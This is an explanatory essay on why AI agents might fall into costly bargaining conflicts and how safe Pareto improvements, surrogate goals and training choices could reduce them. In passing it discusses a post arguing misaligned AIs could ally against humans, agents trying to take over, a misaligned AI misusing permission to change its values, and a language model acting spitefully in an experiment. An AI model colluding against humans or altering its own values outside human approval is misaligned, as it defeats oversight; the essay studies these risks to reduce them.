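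Suppose A thinks B will demand either 40 or 50. If A demands 50, it gets 50 in either case. If it demands 60, it gets 60 when B demands 40, but they fight and A gets 20 when B demands 50. Let q be the probability that B demands 40. Demanding 60 is then worth

60q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 40q,

which is more than 50 when q is above 0.75.

If A and B both put q at 0.8, each expects 52 from demanding 60, so both demand 60, they fight, and each ends up with 20. If both put q at 0.7, each expects only 48 from demanding 60, so both demand 50 and they split the block evenly. The two pairs have the same preferences and ability to calculate. Training that lowered q from 0.8 to 0.7 for both agents, perhaps by giving them fewer practice partners that concede, would replace the fight with an even split. Lowering q for only one agent wouldn't prevent the fight, because demands of 60 and 50 still total 110.

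Neither of the agents that fight considered that the other might also demand 60, but considering it wouldn't necessarily change the result. If B demands 60, A gets 20 whether it demands 50 or 60, so this possibility doesn't affect A's choice between the two. A prefers 60 to 50 as long as it thinks B is more than three times as likely to demand 40 as 50.

For example, suppose each agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will demand 40, a 15 per cent chance that it will demand 50 and a 25 per cent chance that it will demand 60. The expected payoff is 44 from demanding 60, 42.5 from demanding 50 and 40 from demanding 40. Both agents therefore demand 60 and fight, although each thought there was a 25 per cent chance that the other would demand 60.

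Training changes an agent's demand only if it moves q across the threshold. An agent that puts q at 0.3 demands half, and so does one that puts it at 0.6. The threshold also rises as fights become more damaging, as it did when A was unsure how much a fight would hurt B. If a fight left both sides with nothing, the high demand would be the better choice only if q were above 0.83, so the agents at 0.8 would split evenly.

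### Agents that reason alike

Whether better reasoning prevents such fights therefore depends partly on whether it makes agents' expectations compatible. One proposal is that agents could coordinate by thinking alike. If B were an exact copy of A in the same position, it would make whatever demand A made. A would get 20 if it demanded 60, but 50 if it demanded 50, so it should demand half. This reasoning requires an acausal decision theory, under which an agent considers what its choice implies about the choices of similar agents, even if it cannot influence them.

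*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that for any situation and set of goals, some action gives the best chance of success, and that better decision-making means predicting more accurately which action that is. Since there is only one truth to predict, superintelligences should converge on similar methods wherever they started, according to the post. Each could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning, much as two criminals who know each other well might invent the same alibi in separate interrogation rooms.

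Partial similarity can be enough. Suppose A puts q at 0.8, so that it would normally demand 60 and expect 52. If it also sees a 10 per cent chance that B's reasoning mirrors its own, in which case a demand of 60 would lead to a fight, the expected value of demanding 60 falls to 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 52 = 48.8, so A demands half. Even if A were certain that B would demand 40 when reasoning independently, it would demand half if it put the chance of mirroring above one quarter.

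This is probably the strongest reason to think that better reasoning would reduce conflict, but it applies only if the agents think about their choices this way. DiGiovanni replies that two agents can share a decision theory without sharing a decision procedure, the full process that leads from evidence to a choice. They may describe the dispute differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts where exact calculation is too hard. They may also start with different evidence. DiGiovanni expects rational agents to fall into several clusters, with each agent able to predict accurately only the members of its own cluster by looking at itself.

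Unlike weather prediction, which may have a single best method, bargaining has none, because how well a method works depends on the other agents it meets. If A learned to bargain among agents that usually concede and B learned among agents that usually hold out, each may have the best method for the agents it learned among. A and B may also have to bargain before either comes close to ideal reasoning.

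The argument for convergence is more persuasive when both agents want the same joint outcome. In the post's main example, AIs must decide whether to cooperate with each other against humans. Even if they merged their values into a single successor, they would have to agree on how much weight to give each AI's values, which is another bargaining problem.

Mirroring is also less clearly defined when the agents' positions differ. If B can use only 50 units, A might think of B as making the same demand as A or as following the same rule. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, these two assumptions lead to different divisions.

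### The prior selection problem

Economic models often avoid this difficulty by assuming that players have a common prior. Clifton argues that AI agents from different developers wouldn't have one by default, and calls the task of giving them compatible priors the prior selection problem.

In Clifton's example, A threatens to do B damage worth 100 unless B pays 30. B can't tell whether A has bound itself to carry out the threat. B does better to pay if it thinks the chance that A is bound is above 0.3.

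Suppose A can bind itself. It thinks 0.5 is the sensible prior, assumes B agrees, and makes the threat. But B's prior is 0.2, so B refuses and A carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. If both priors had been 0.5, B would have paid, and if both had been 0.2, A would have expected a refusal and made no threat. In this model, agents with a common prior never carry out threats.

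Clifton argues that there may be many reasonable priors to choose from, particularly for an agent whose beliefs are a complicated property of a neural network. Developers could agree on one, or on a standard for how well a belief should fit the evidence both agents have seen. They couldn't just average the beliefs the agents report, because B would understate its belief that A was serious.

Agents wouldn't necessarily solve the problem by revealing their beliefs, either. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that players whose beliefs are inconsistent with each other may still have wrong expectations after those beliefs become common knowledge.

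The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to describing this in terms of priors and equilibria. Shah argued that the basic problem is that an agent doesn't know who its partner is, and that treating both agents as ideal reasoners that differ only in their priors encourages solutions that would fail with real, imperfect agents. Shah also argued that developers who could fully coordinate their agents' priors might as well deploy a single agent. One reply is that developers might reach a narrower agreement that covers only how their agents form beliefs in the highest-stakes disputes.

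Shah's objection is mainly about which research would be useful. It doesn't make training less important, because an agent's expectations of an unknown partner and the partner's behaviour may both come from training. Shah also suggested that outcomes should be fairly good if even one agent knows its partner. In DiGiovanni's example, B could gain that knowledge by reading A's program. The two would then avoid a fight, but B might get 40 instead of 50.

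### What behaviour does not reveal

Agents with different priors might still come to agree by watching how others behave. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* shows that sometimes no amount of such evidence is enough. Its example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of some money. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

People often refuse low offers. They may dislike unfair treatment, or they may want a reputation for refusing it because they think they might play again. Suppose a responder regards any offer below 0.4 of the money as unfair. When it receives one, it acts as if it deducted two amounts from the offer's value, one for the unfairness and one for the harm to its future prospects. Whether these amounts are 0.15 and 0.05 or 0.05 and 0.15, it refuses anything below 0.2, so a proposer couldn't tell which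 responder it faced however many such games it watched.

The responder's reason for refusing low offers matters when both players know that they will never meet again and that nobody else is watching, because the responder then has no reputation to protect. It refuses offers below 0.15 if it mainly dislikes unfairness, but only those below 0.05 if it mainly cares about its reputation.

Two proposers have seen the same games and differ only in their priors. The first gives the two explanations equal odds, so it should offer slightly more than 0.15 and keep almost 0.85. The second is 90 per cent sure of the reputation explanation. It expects about 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 from offering slightly more than 0.05, so it makes that lower offer. If the responder in fact dislikes unfairness, it refuses the lower offer and both players get nothing.

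Clifton chose these numbers to produce a bad outcome, and the advantage of the lower offer is tiny. A proposer could also learn more from other evidence, such as how the responder behaves when it knows a game is anonymous. But the problem is likely to be worse among strategic agents than in a laboratory. Each agent has to consider what the others believe about it, so more explanations fit the same record. Some agents will also hide their motives, because an agent that only wants a reputation for refusing unfair offers benefits if others think it would refuse them even when its reputation isn't at stake.

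A record of small disputes can leave the same kind of gap, because it may not show how a counterpart will behave when more is at stake. No matter how many small disputes two agents have watched, one may still put q at 0.8 and the other at 0.7. They would then demand 60 and 50 in their first large dispute.

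## Agreements that limit the damage when demands clash

Better reasoning might help A and B lose less when their demands clash, even if it doesn't make those demands compatible. They are still competing for 100 units of computing power, and a fight leaves each with the equivalent of 20. If both insist on 60, they could keep those demands but agree beforehand to settle the clash in a less destructive way. Their bargaining dispositions would then have more effect on how they divide the computing power than on how much they lose to the conflict.

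### Programs that read each other

Agents that can read each other's policies can make conditional commitments, which bind each agent to act in a way that depends on what the other has committed to. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. In a program equilibrium, no player would gain by submitting a different program.

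Programs of this kind can make cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even if the players meet only once. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a program, from a 1984 paper, that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and betrays otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player submits a program that betrays instead, the other's program betrays too, and each gets 1.

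Programs are less helpful for dividing a block of computing power, because they can support almost any division that gives both agents more than 20, and A and B still have to choose one. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains why choosing a division is harder than agreeing to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players in that game expect betrayal without an agreement, so they can see that cooperation is an improvement, whereas bargainers may disagree about what would happen without an agreement.

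In the earlier example, A and B each expect 52 from demanding 60, because each sees an 80 per cent chance that the other will ask for only 40. No division of 100 units gives both agents 52, so at least one will reject any fixed split, even though they are about to fight and get 20 each. They can't easily resolve the disagreement by comparing their expectations, because each has a reason to claim that it expects to win.

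### Improving on a clash without predicting it

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) looked for agreements that don't require anyone to predict the negotiation. In their model, people delegate a game to representatives and can't assign probabilities to how the representatives will play it. A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off, however the representatives play.

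*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses a choice between letting two people play Chicken and giving each of them $5 to illustrate the problem. Which is better depends on how they would play Chicken. But a second version of Chicken that pays both of them more in every outcome is better than the first however they play, as long as they would play both versions the same way.

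*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, April 2026) gives simulated conflict as an example. A and B bargain as they otherwise would, but if their demands clash, they honour the result of a simulated war. If they are evenly matched, each has an even chance of winning the whole block in the simulation, so a clash is worth 50 to each instead of 20. Each agent's expected payoff from demanding 60 rises from 52 to 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58. Both would accept this, even though each is wrong about what the other will demand.

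However, the arrangement makes high demands less risky. An agent that thinks the other side has a 70 per cent chance of making a low demand would normally ask for 50. With a simulated war, it expects 57 from demanding 60, so it asks for 60. If B is certain that the arrangement would make A demand 60, B expects 50 from joining and 52 from staying out. B therefore stays out, and any clash leads to a real fight.

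The agents therefore need to bargain as if a clash would still do as much damage as before. DiGiovanni describes two possible standards for this. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand as it would if its counterpart had not joined the agreement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not join.

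An agent that expects most counterparts to join an agreement might demand 60 from everyone, even though it would have demanded 50 from a particular counterpart if it had known that counterpart would stay out. This satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. If that counterpart also demands 50, the two fight because the agent expected an agreement that never happened. Researchers haven't settled which of the two standards counterparts would require.

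To remove the temptation to demand more, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that A and B agree not to fight and sell an outsider a contract that pays whatever their demands would have wasted. If they clash, A and B keep 20 units each and the outsider receives the other 60. If the outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a clash and expects no other waste, the contract is worth 6 units. A and B can split that price, so each gains 3 whatever happens. Adding 3 to every payoff doesn't change which demand is best for either of them.

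For this to work, A and B must make no other commitments before the sale, because otherwise they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. The outsider must have no influence over their bargaining, and the price must stay hidden until they finish bargaining. The contract saves the computing power, but A and B still lose most of what they would have lost in a fight.

### Surrogate goals

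A surrogate goal is a goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of the agent's original goals. Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

In Clifton's earlier example, B doubts A's threat and refuses to pay 30, so A carries out the threat. Suppose this costs A 10.

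Now suppose B's developer makes B care about a file of random digits, so that B minds its deletion as much as the original damage. A would lose 9 by deleting the file, instead of the 10 it would lose by doing the real damage. B responds the same way to either threat if they are equally credible, so A does better to threaten the file. B refuses again and A deletes the file, but B's owner loses nothing of value. If B had put the chance that A was bound to carry out its threat at 50 per cent, it would have paid 30 whichever threat A made.

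B is as willing to give in as before, so A has no reason to change how much it demands. DiGiovanni notes that B only needs a credible policy of conceding to threats against the file as often as it would concede to real ones, and doesn't need to change its goals in everything it does.

In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann warns that the two sides will usually not know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is to the side making it. If threatening the file is less attractive to A than threatening real damage, A will go back to threatening real damage. If it is more attractive, A may make threats it would not otherwise have made. A surrogate goal also offers no protection when A benefits directly from the harm, for example by taking computing power it wants to use.

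### Renegotiation

Agents can also agree to change the outcome of a clash without changing anyone's goals. In DiGiovanni's example, A and B are negotiating over what values to give a successor agent, and each submits a program to a central server. A's program demands 50 per cent whatever happens. B's demands 80 per cent and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands total 130 per cent, so the device goes off.

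Each agent can instead submit a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its original policy.
2. If both programs renegotiate, it works out what would happen if both followed their original policies.
3. If the result would be a conflict, it proposes an outcome that is better for both agents.
4. If the two proposals match, both programs carry out the new outcome. Otherwise, both follow their original policies.

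A still demands 50 per cent and B still demands 80. When these demands clash, both programs propose that the agents each try to take over without using a doomsday device. The proposals match, so the device stays off. The agents still face a destructive struggle, but they avoid the worst outcome without agreeing on what share would be fair.

The agents could still fail to agree if they propose different improvements. A might prefer to settle the matter by a coin toss, while B prefers a simulated war that it is likely to win. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem. The agents again face part of the original bargaining problem, but now they disagree about how to share the gains from avoiding a conflict.

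### A limit on the losses

DiGiovanni and colleagues found a partial solution, which they illustrate with two AI assistants, A and B, scheduling a meeting for their owners. Slot 1 is worth 3 to A's owner and 1 to B's, and slot 2 is worth 1 to A's owner and 3 to B's. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing.

Each assistant may insist on its owner's favourite slot because it thinks the other will probably give way. Suppose A insists on slot 1 but will accept slot 3 if B refuses. Slot 3 is worth 1 to B's owner, the same as slot 1, so B gains nothing by refusing slot 1 to get the fallback. B can offer the same fallback for the same reason, and if both do so, the owners meet in slot 3 instead of not meeting at all.

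A coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would be better for both owners, with an average payoff of 2 each. But it would give B a reason to refuse slot 1, so A might be unwilling to offer it.

The general method lets each agent list several outcomes it would accept instead of conflict. If the lists overlap, a rule picks an efficient outcome from those on both lists. Each agent can make its list depend on the other's. Otherwise, an agent that added a modest fallback might get the fallback when it could have had something better.

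DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent never expects to do worse by adding fallbacks that are no better for its counterpart than conceding completely. If all agents add them, each gets at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which is roughly what it would get by fully conceding to the others. This holds even if the agents aren't in equilibrium or have inaccurate beliefs about each other.

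The guarantee matters most when conflict would be worse than surrender, as with the doomsday device. It helps much less in A and B's dispute over computing power. An agent that conceded the whole block would get nothing, while a fight would leave it with 20, so fighting already meets the guarantee. The agents might still agree to something better, but DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents with some beliefs consistent with their conditions would go no further than the guarantee. Even if the theorem applies, whether agents get into ordinary but damaging fights could still depend on their dispositions.

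### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The theorem assumes that agents choose their programs independently, so neither can influence the other by committing first. It therefore doesn't cover the commitment races described earlier. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need this assumption, but says this needs a more careful check.

Agents must also be certain that offering a fallback won't lead others to bargain harder against them. The argument for this assumption is that an agent can offer the fallback only to counterparts that don't respond to the offer by bargaining harder. A counterpart that bargained harder to exploit the fallback would lose it.

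This is the most contested assumption. DiGiovanni acknowledges that an agent might react to a simple fact, such as whether its counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and may not examine the exact terms because it fears exploitation. The program in the 2024 paper also offers the fallback unconditionally, so a counterpart has little to lose by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni thinks making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but has not confirmed it formally.

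Finally, agents must be able to verify what their counterparts would have done in other circumstances. A needs to know that B would have demanded at least 80 per cent even if A had not agreed to renegotiate. In the model, A could learn this by reading B's program, but real agents may be much harder to read. Surrogate goals might avoid this problem if B could prove that it had given its successor a new goal and left all the bargaining to that successor. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores another option, in which agents make commitments that others can verify afterwards.

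### Oesterheld's doubts

Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements. As DiGiovanni explains it, showing that an agreement is better than the agents' default strategies doesn't show that it is better than every alternative.

Suppose B currently plans to send a representative with its ordinary goals. Giving the representative a surrogate goal is better for both sides however the representatives bargain. But B could also tell this representative to concede less often, and may prefer to, because a threat that A carries out will only delete a worthless file. A might foresee this and go back to threatening real damage. The proof that the surrogate goal improves on B's original plan doesn't rule this out.

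One possible answer is for an agent to adopt the surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining decisions. It would then make those decisions as an agent that really cares about the file. The approach in the 2024 paper is instead to look for changes that improve on any strategies the agents might have chosen.

Oesterheld also worries about decisions made long before a negotiation. An owner who expects to use surrogate goals in 20 years might train AI systems differently in the meantime. If developers think agreements will make conflict less harmful, they may train more stubborn agents. Those agents would be more dangerous to any counterpart that stays out of the agreement.

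### How early mistakes could prevent agreement

According to DiGiovanni's agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default. DiGiovanni argues that this is not overwhelmingly likely, because AIs or their developers could lock out the option before they understand its value.

An early AI might hastily commit to a demand in a way that rules out renegotiation. It might also set its demands before adopting a surrogate goal, which could make others unwilling to accept that goal. Even without these mistakes, a conflict could break out before the agents have an agreement in place.

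Forbidding an AI from changing its values without human approval is a sensible safety rule, but it could also prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving AI could never adopt one. DiGiovanni suggests an exception that would allow a surrogate goal when the AI cannot consult humans. This exception would need careful limits, since a misaligned AI might misuse permission to change its own values.

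### Is willingness to join a trained disposition?

These agreements can make a stubborn demand less destructive, but only if both agents join. If training gave an agent a lasting tendency to join or stay out, that tendency would itself be a bargaining disposition.

The 2024 theorem suggests that rational agents would join such agreements without special training if its conditions hold. But it shows only that an agent expects to do no worse by offering a fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an agent will offer one when it is indifferent. An agent trained never to show flexibility might refuse in those cases and still maximise its expected utility.

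An agent's beliefs could also keep it from joining such an agreement. Suppose A expects 52 from bargaining without a simulated war. If A says it is willing to use one, it expects 58 if B joins and doesn't change its demand. But B might refuse and demand 60, in which case they fight and A gets 20. If these are the only two possibilities, A should offer to join only if it thinks the chance of that refusal is below about 16 per cent. Training against partners that exploit every concession could easily push A's estimate above that.

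Spite could also make A refuse a simulated war, though it would have to be strong. On average, A and B each get 30 more from a simulated war than from a real one. If A counts every unit B gains as a loss of s units to itself, its net benefit is 30 − 30s, so it refuses only if s is above 1. If the simulation saved B 90 and A only 30, A would refuse at any s above one third.

Researchers are looking for ways to influence this disposition. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for agents built on language models. DiGiovanni plans to test whether models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and suggests adding good explanations of these improvements to the models' training data. The agenda concentrates on clear errors of this kind because trying to change how models bargain more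 broadly could have harmful side effects.

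## How training could shape a rational agent's bargaining

Training can affect how a rational agent bargains by shaping its goals and its beliefs about other agents. A developer can also change how an agent bargains without changing that agent, because other agents respond to what they think the developer tends to build.

### Spite and the bargaining range

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. Their definition covers general ill will, hostility towards a particular group, and a desire for revenge even where revenge deters nobody.

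A simple way to model spite is to let each agent subtract s times the other's payoff from its own. Suppose A would win a fight over a block of computing power with probability p, and fighting costs each side c. If A receives a share x in a peaceful division, its utility is

x − s(1 − x) = (1 + s)x − s.

If they fight, A's expected payoff is p − c and B's is 1 − p − c, so A's utility is

(p − c) − s(1 − p − c) = (1 + s)p − s − (1 − s)c.

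A therefore prefers peace if x is above p − c(1 − s)/(1 + s). By the same reasoning, B prefers peace if x is below p + c(1 − s)/(1 + s). The width of the bargaining range is

2c(1 − s)/(1 + s).

The 1 − s appears because B's loss in a fight offsets part of A's own. The 1 + s appears because A now wants each unit of the block both to have it and to keep it from B.

When c is 0.1, the range is 0.2 wide without spite. At s = 0.5 it shrinks to about 0.067, so two equally strong agents would have to settle between 0.467 and 0.533. At s = 1 the range vanishes. Each agent then cares only about the difference between their payoffs, so the dispute is zero-sum and no outcome is better for both than a fight. By the agents' own preferences, the fight isn't costly conflict, although their owners still lose 0.2 between them. Goodwill widens the range. If each agent added half the other's payoff to its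 own, the range would run from 0.2 to 0.8.

Spite does less damage when only one agent is spiteful. If A has s at 0.5 and B has no spite, A needs at least 0.467 and B will concede up to 0.6, so they can still agree. Clifton describes the extreme of pure spite, where an agent cares only about making its counterpart worse off. A purely spiteful A would accept only divisions that leave B with less than a fight would, so B would reject them all. Clifton thinks such extremes are unlikely and worries more about milder spite, which makes the other causes of conflict worse.

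For example, suppose again that A can demand half, which B will certainly accept, or 0.58, which B may refuse. Without spite, A makes the high demand only if it thinks B is more than 56 per cent likely to accept. With s at 0.5, an even split is worth 0.25 to A, a successful high demand is worth 0.37 and a fight is worth 0.2, so A makes the high demand if it thinks B is more than about 29 per cent likely to accept. An agent that puts the chance at 40 per cent would therefore demand 0.58 instead of half because of spite, even though by its own estimate this carries a 60 per cent chance of a fight.

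### Appetite for risk and unforgiving agents

Appetite for risk also narrows the bargaining range, even when it is mild. When A and B valued a share x at x squared, no division satisfied both. If they value it at x to the power 1.2, each needs a share of about 0.466 to match the 0.4 it expects from a fight, which leaves a range about as narrow as the one with s at 0.5. The range is empty when the power is above about 1.32.

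A trusted coin toss for the whole block would still satisfy agents that like risk, but it would not help two agents with s = 1, because whatever one gains, the other loses. A developer choosing which of these tendencies to remove from an agent would probably do better to remove spite first.

Clifton adds unforgivingness to the list of conflict-prone preferences. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept any settlement except the one it prefers. If two such agents prefer different settlements, they behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to commit.

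### How training could select for spite

Developers have little reason to make an agent spiteful on purpose, but they could do so by accident. Suppose a developer trains two agents in the same environment and keeps the one with the higher score. An agent that gives up 1 point to reduce its rival's score by 3 gains 2 points relative to its rival. Whether the developer keeps an agent depends on its score minus its rival's, which is the utility function above with s equal to 1.

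The pressure is weaker in a larger group. If the developer trains eleven agents and compares each with the average of the other ten, harming one rival counts only a tenth as much. That corresponds to an s of 0.1 and a bargaining range of about 0.16. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents can face similar pressure when their tasks are directly opposed, such as when several must each try to control a limited resource. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* considers the problem in research tournaments, where people submit strategies that all play each other.

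In an experiment reported in *neuralFOMO* (2025), the language model Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower its opponent's score.

Agents could also learn spite from people. Macé and colleagues note that human negotiators often treat a dispute as closer to zero-sum than it is, and that people take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence. An agent that learns to negotiate by imitating people may also learn to retaliate as they do.

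Training may also fail to remove punishments that are far too harsh. Suppose a group of agents learns to cooperate because each threatens to punish any breach forever. If no breach occurs during training, no agent carries out its threat, so training does not correct it. The problem appears only later, when an agent meets an unfamiliar agent with different habits. Macé and colleagues suggest that an agent might even come to value punishment for its own sake, if that is simpler to learn than judging case by case when punishment is worthwhile.

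Macé and colleagues propose remedies that would take fairly little effort. Developers could select agents on their absolute scores, replace some zero-sum games in training with other tasks that teach the same skills, and filter out examples of pointless retaliation. But an agent that never punishes anyone is easy to exploit, so developers would need tests that distinguish spite from sensible deterrence, which Macé and colleagues say the field still has to develop.

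### How a few stubborn agents change the rest

Training can affect how rational agents bargain even if they have no unusual preferences themselves. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, a rational agent that pretends to be stubborn gives in once its counterpart calls its bluff. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyzes the case where there is a small chance that the agent really is stubborn.

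Suppose two agents, A and B, can't use a block of computing power until they agree how to divide it. Each is probably rational, but might be a stubborn type that always demands 0.6 of the block and refuses anything less. Both know how likely this is. They discount the future at a rate of 0.1 a month, so a share loses about a tenth of its value with each month of delay.

A rational agent that asked for less than 0.6 would reveal that it wasn't stubborn, and its counterpart would then wait for it to give in. So rational agents demand 0.6 as well. Since the demands total 1.2, A and B each wait for the other to concede. Whoever concedes gets 0.4, and the other gets 0.6.

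*Bargaining and Reputation* (Levin, 2006) gives a simplified version of the model that can be used to calculate how long A and B wait. By delaying the 0.4 it could have now, B loses 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a month. If A gives way, B gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. B's loss from waiting and its expected gain balance if A concedes at a rate of 0.04/0.2 = 0.2 a month. B would never give way if A conceded faster than this, and would give way immediately if A conceded more slowly. The same calculation gives B a rate of 0.2 a month.

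Only rational agents concede, so the longer an agent holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. Suppose A has a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn and B a 1 per cent chance. At these rates, B would become certain that A was stubborn after about 15 months, while A would need about 23 months to become certain about B. This can't be an equilibrium, because a rational B would give up at 15 months, and a rational A, expecting this, would stop conceding shortly before then.

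Both agents must therefore become certain at the same time, which requires B to concede at once with probability 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.8, or about 0.81 if B is rational. If B doesn't concede, A raises its estimate that B is stubborn from 1 to 5 per cent, and the two are evenly matched from then on.

A rational A expects 0.56 from this dispute and a rational B expects 0.4. A does better only because one in twenty agents like A is stubborn. If one in twenty agents like B were also stubborn, neither side would concede at the start. They would wait about two and a half months on average, each would expect 0.4, and the delay would waste a fifth of the block's value.

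These figures give developers a reason to compete over how stubborn their agents are. If both start at 5 per cent, B's developer could remove most of the waste by lowering its figure to 1 per cent, but its rational agents would be no better or worse off. Raising the figure to 25 per cent would give those agents 0.56. A's developer could then respond by raising its own.

Demanding more also has a drawback in this model. Suppose A's stubborn type demands 0.55 while B's still demands 0.6, and each agent is 1 per cent likely to be stubborn. A then concedes at a rate of 0.3 and B at about 0.27, so A builds a reputation for stubbornness faster, and B gives way at the start 40 per cent of the time. If each agent's chance of being stubborn were one in a million, that figure would rise to 78 per cent. Abreu and Gul prove that when agents have many possible demands to imitate, delay disappears as stubborn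 types become very rare. Equally patient agents then get equal shares.

Human subjects behave somewhat as the theory predicts. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer introduced stubborn types into a laboratory version of the game and found that subjects imitated them.

More capability would not necessarily remove this effect, since the rational agents in the model already play an equilibrium. Competition might not remove the stubborn agents either. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, assumed that agents incur a small penalty for behaving rationally, because rational behaviour is more sophisticated than following a fixed rule. However small the penalty, every stable population in their model includes some agents that follow fixed rules.

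Letting A read B's code could remove the effect. If A could see that B was rational, B could no longer benefit from A's doubts about whether it was. But if B really was stubborn, it could use the same inspection to prove it.

### Fielding an agent with a visible disposition

A car seller who wants at least 10,000 can send an agent who earns a commission only if the car sells for at least that much. Buyers who know this have no reason to bargain for less. The logic goes back to Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which discusses wage talks, tariff negotiations and out-of-court settlements. Schelling's retrospective, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, repeats the essay's central claim that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", because a party that cannot give way leaves the decision to the other side.

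A developer could achieve the same thing through training. Suppose B sets the terms and can see that A is spiteful, with s at 0.5. B then has to offer A at least 0.467, compared with 0.4 if A had no spite. A's owner gains 0.067 without a fight.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, study games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions and can see each other's preferences. They show that in almost every such game, and for almost any kind of bias, a player gains from having some amount of the bias. Depending on the game, the helpful bias may be spite or altruism, overconfidence or underconfidence. A person can therefore gain in almost any such game by delegating to an agent whose preferences differ from their own.

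The proof compares two effects of a small bias. First, the player no longer chooses exactly the best action for itself, but this barely lowers its payoff, because payoffs are almost flat near the best action. Second, opponents change their behaviour in response, which usually affects the player's payoff much more. If their response hurts the player, a small bias in the opposite direction will help.

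Here is their example of overconfidence with numbers added. Two agents, A and B, sell similar products. If one sells x units and the other sells y, the first earns 14 − x − 0.8y on each unit. An unbiased agent maximises its actual earnings, while an overconfident one believes it earns 1.8 more per unit than it does. The table gives A's actual earnings, then B's.

| | B unbiased | B overconfident |
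|---|---|---|
| A unbiased | 25.0, 25.0 | 20.9, 25.9 |
| A overconfident | 25.9, 20.9 | 21.7, 21.7 |

An overconfident A sells more, and B, foreseeing this, sells less. Each developer does better with an overconfident agent whatever the other developer does, yet when both use one, each gets 21.7 instead of the 25 they could have had. In this game, selection settles at almost exactly this degree of overconfidence. The outcome fits the definition of costly conflict even though nobody fights, and the agents reach it without misjudging each other's behaviour.

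The theorem doesn't cover every kind of bargaining. Heifetz and colleagues note that their method doesn't work for games with only a few possible actions, or for endlessly repeated games, because those have too many equilibria to predict which one a small bias would lead to.

Delegating to an agent can make people bargain more fairly or more selfishly. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed beforehand than in person, probably because they couldn't change course in anger partway through. It also cites studies in which delegation made people more selfish or more willing to cheat. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues (2025) in which the results of delegated bargaining still varied substantially depending on who owned the agent.

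Evolutionary theory offers some hope that agents who can see each other's preferences would avoid inefficient outcomes. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models agents who meet in random pairs, act on their preferences, and multiply according to their actual payoffs. When preferences are visible, only efficient outcomes are stable. If a population were at an inefficient outcome, a new type could spread by treating the others as they treat each other and reaching the better outcome with its own kind.

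This differs from the sales example because Dekel and colleagues allow any preferences to appear, while the sales example varies only overconfidence. Their result also describes the long-run outcome of selection. A handful of AI developers, each releasing a few models a year, may not produce enough variety or generations to reach that outcome before a serious dispute occurs.

### When nobody can see the disposition

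The advantage of a visible disposition comes entirely from how others respond to it. Suppose A is spiteful, with s at 0.5, but B can't tell and offers A 0.42. A refuses because it needs at least 0.467, and they fight. Each owner gets 0.4, so A's owner loses 0.02 compared with accepting the offer, and B's owner loses 0.18. Competition works against A's hidden spite, but slowly, because most of the loss falls on B's owner.

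Dekel and colleagues find that when players cannot observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with its actual payoffs. This supports the view that competition eliminates temperament. But they also find that every strict equilibrium, in which any player that changed its strategy alone would do worse, is stable. If a game has several strict equilibria, selection can leave a population at any of them, and early training may determine which one.

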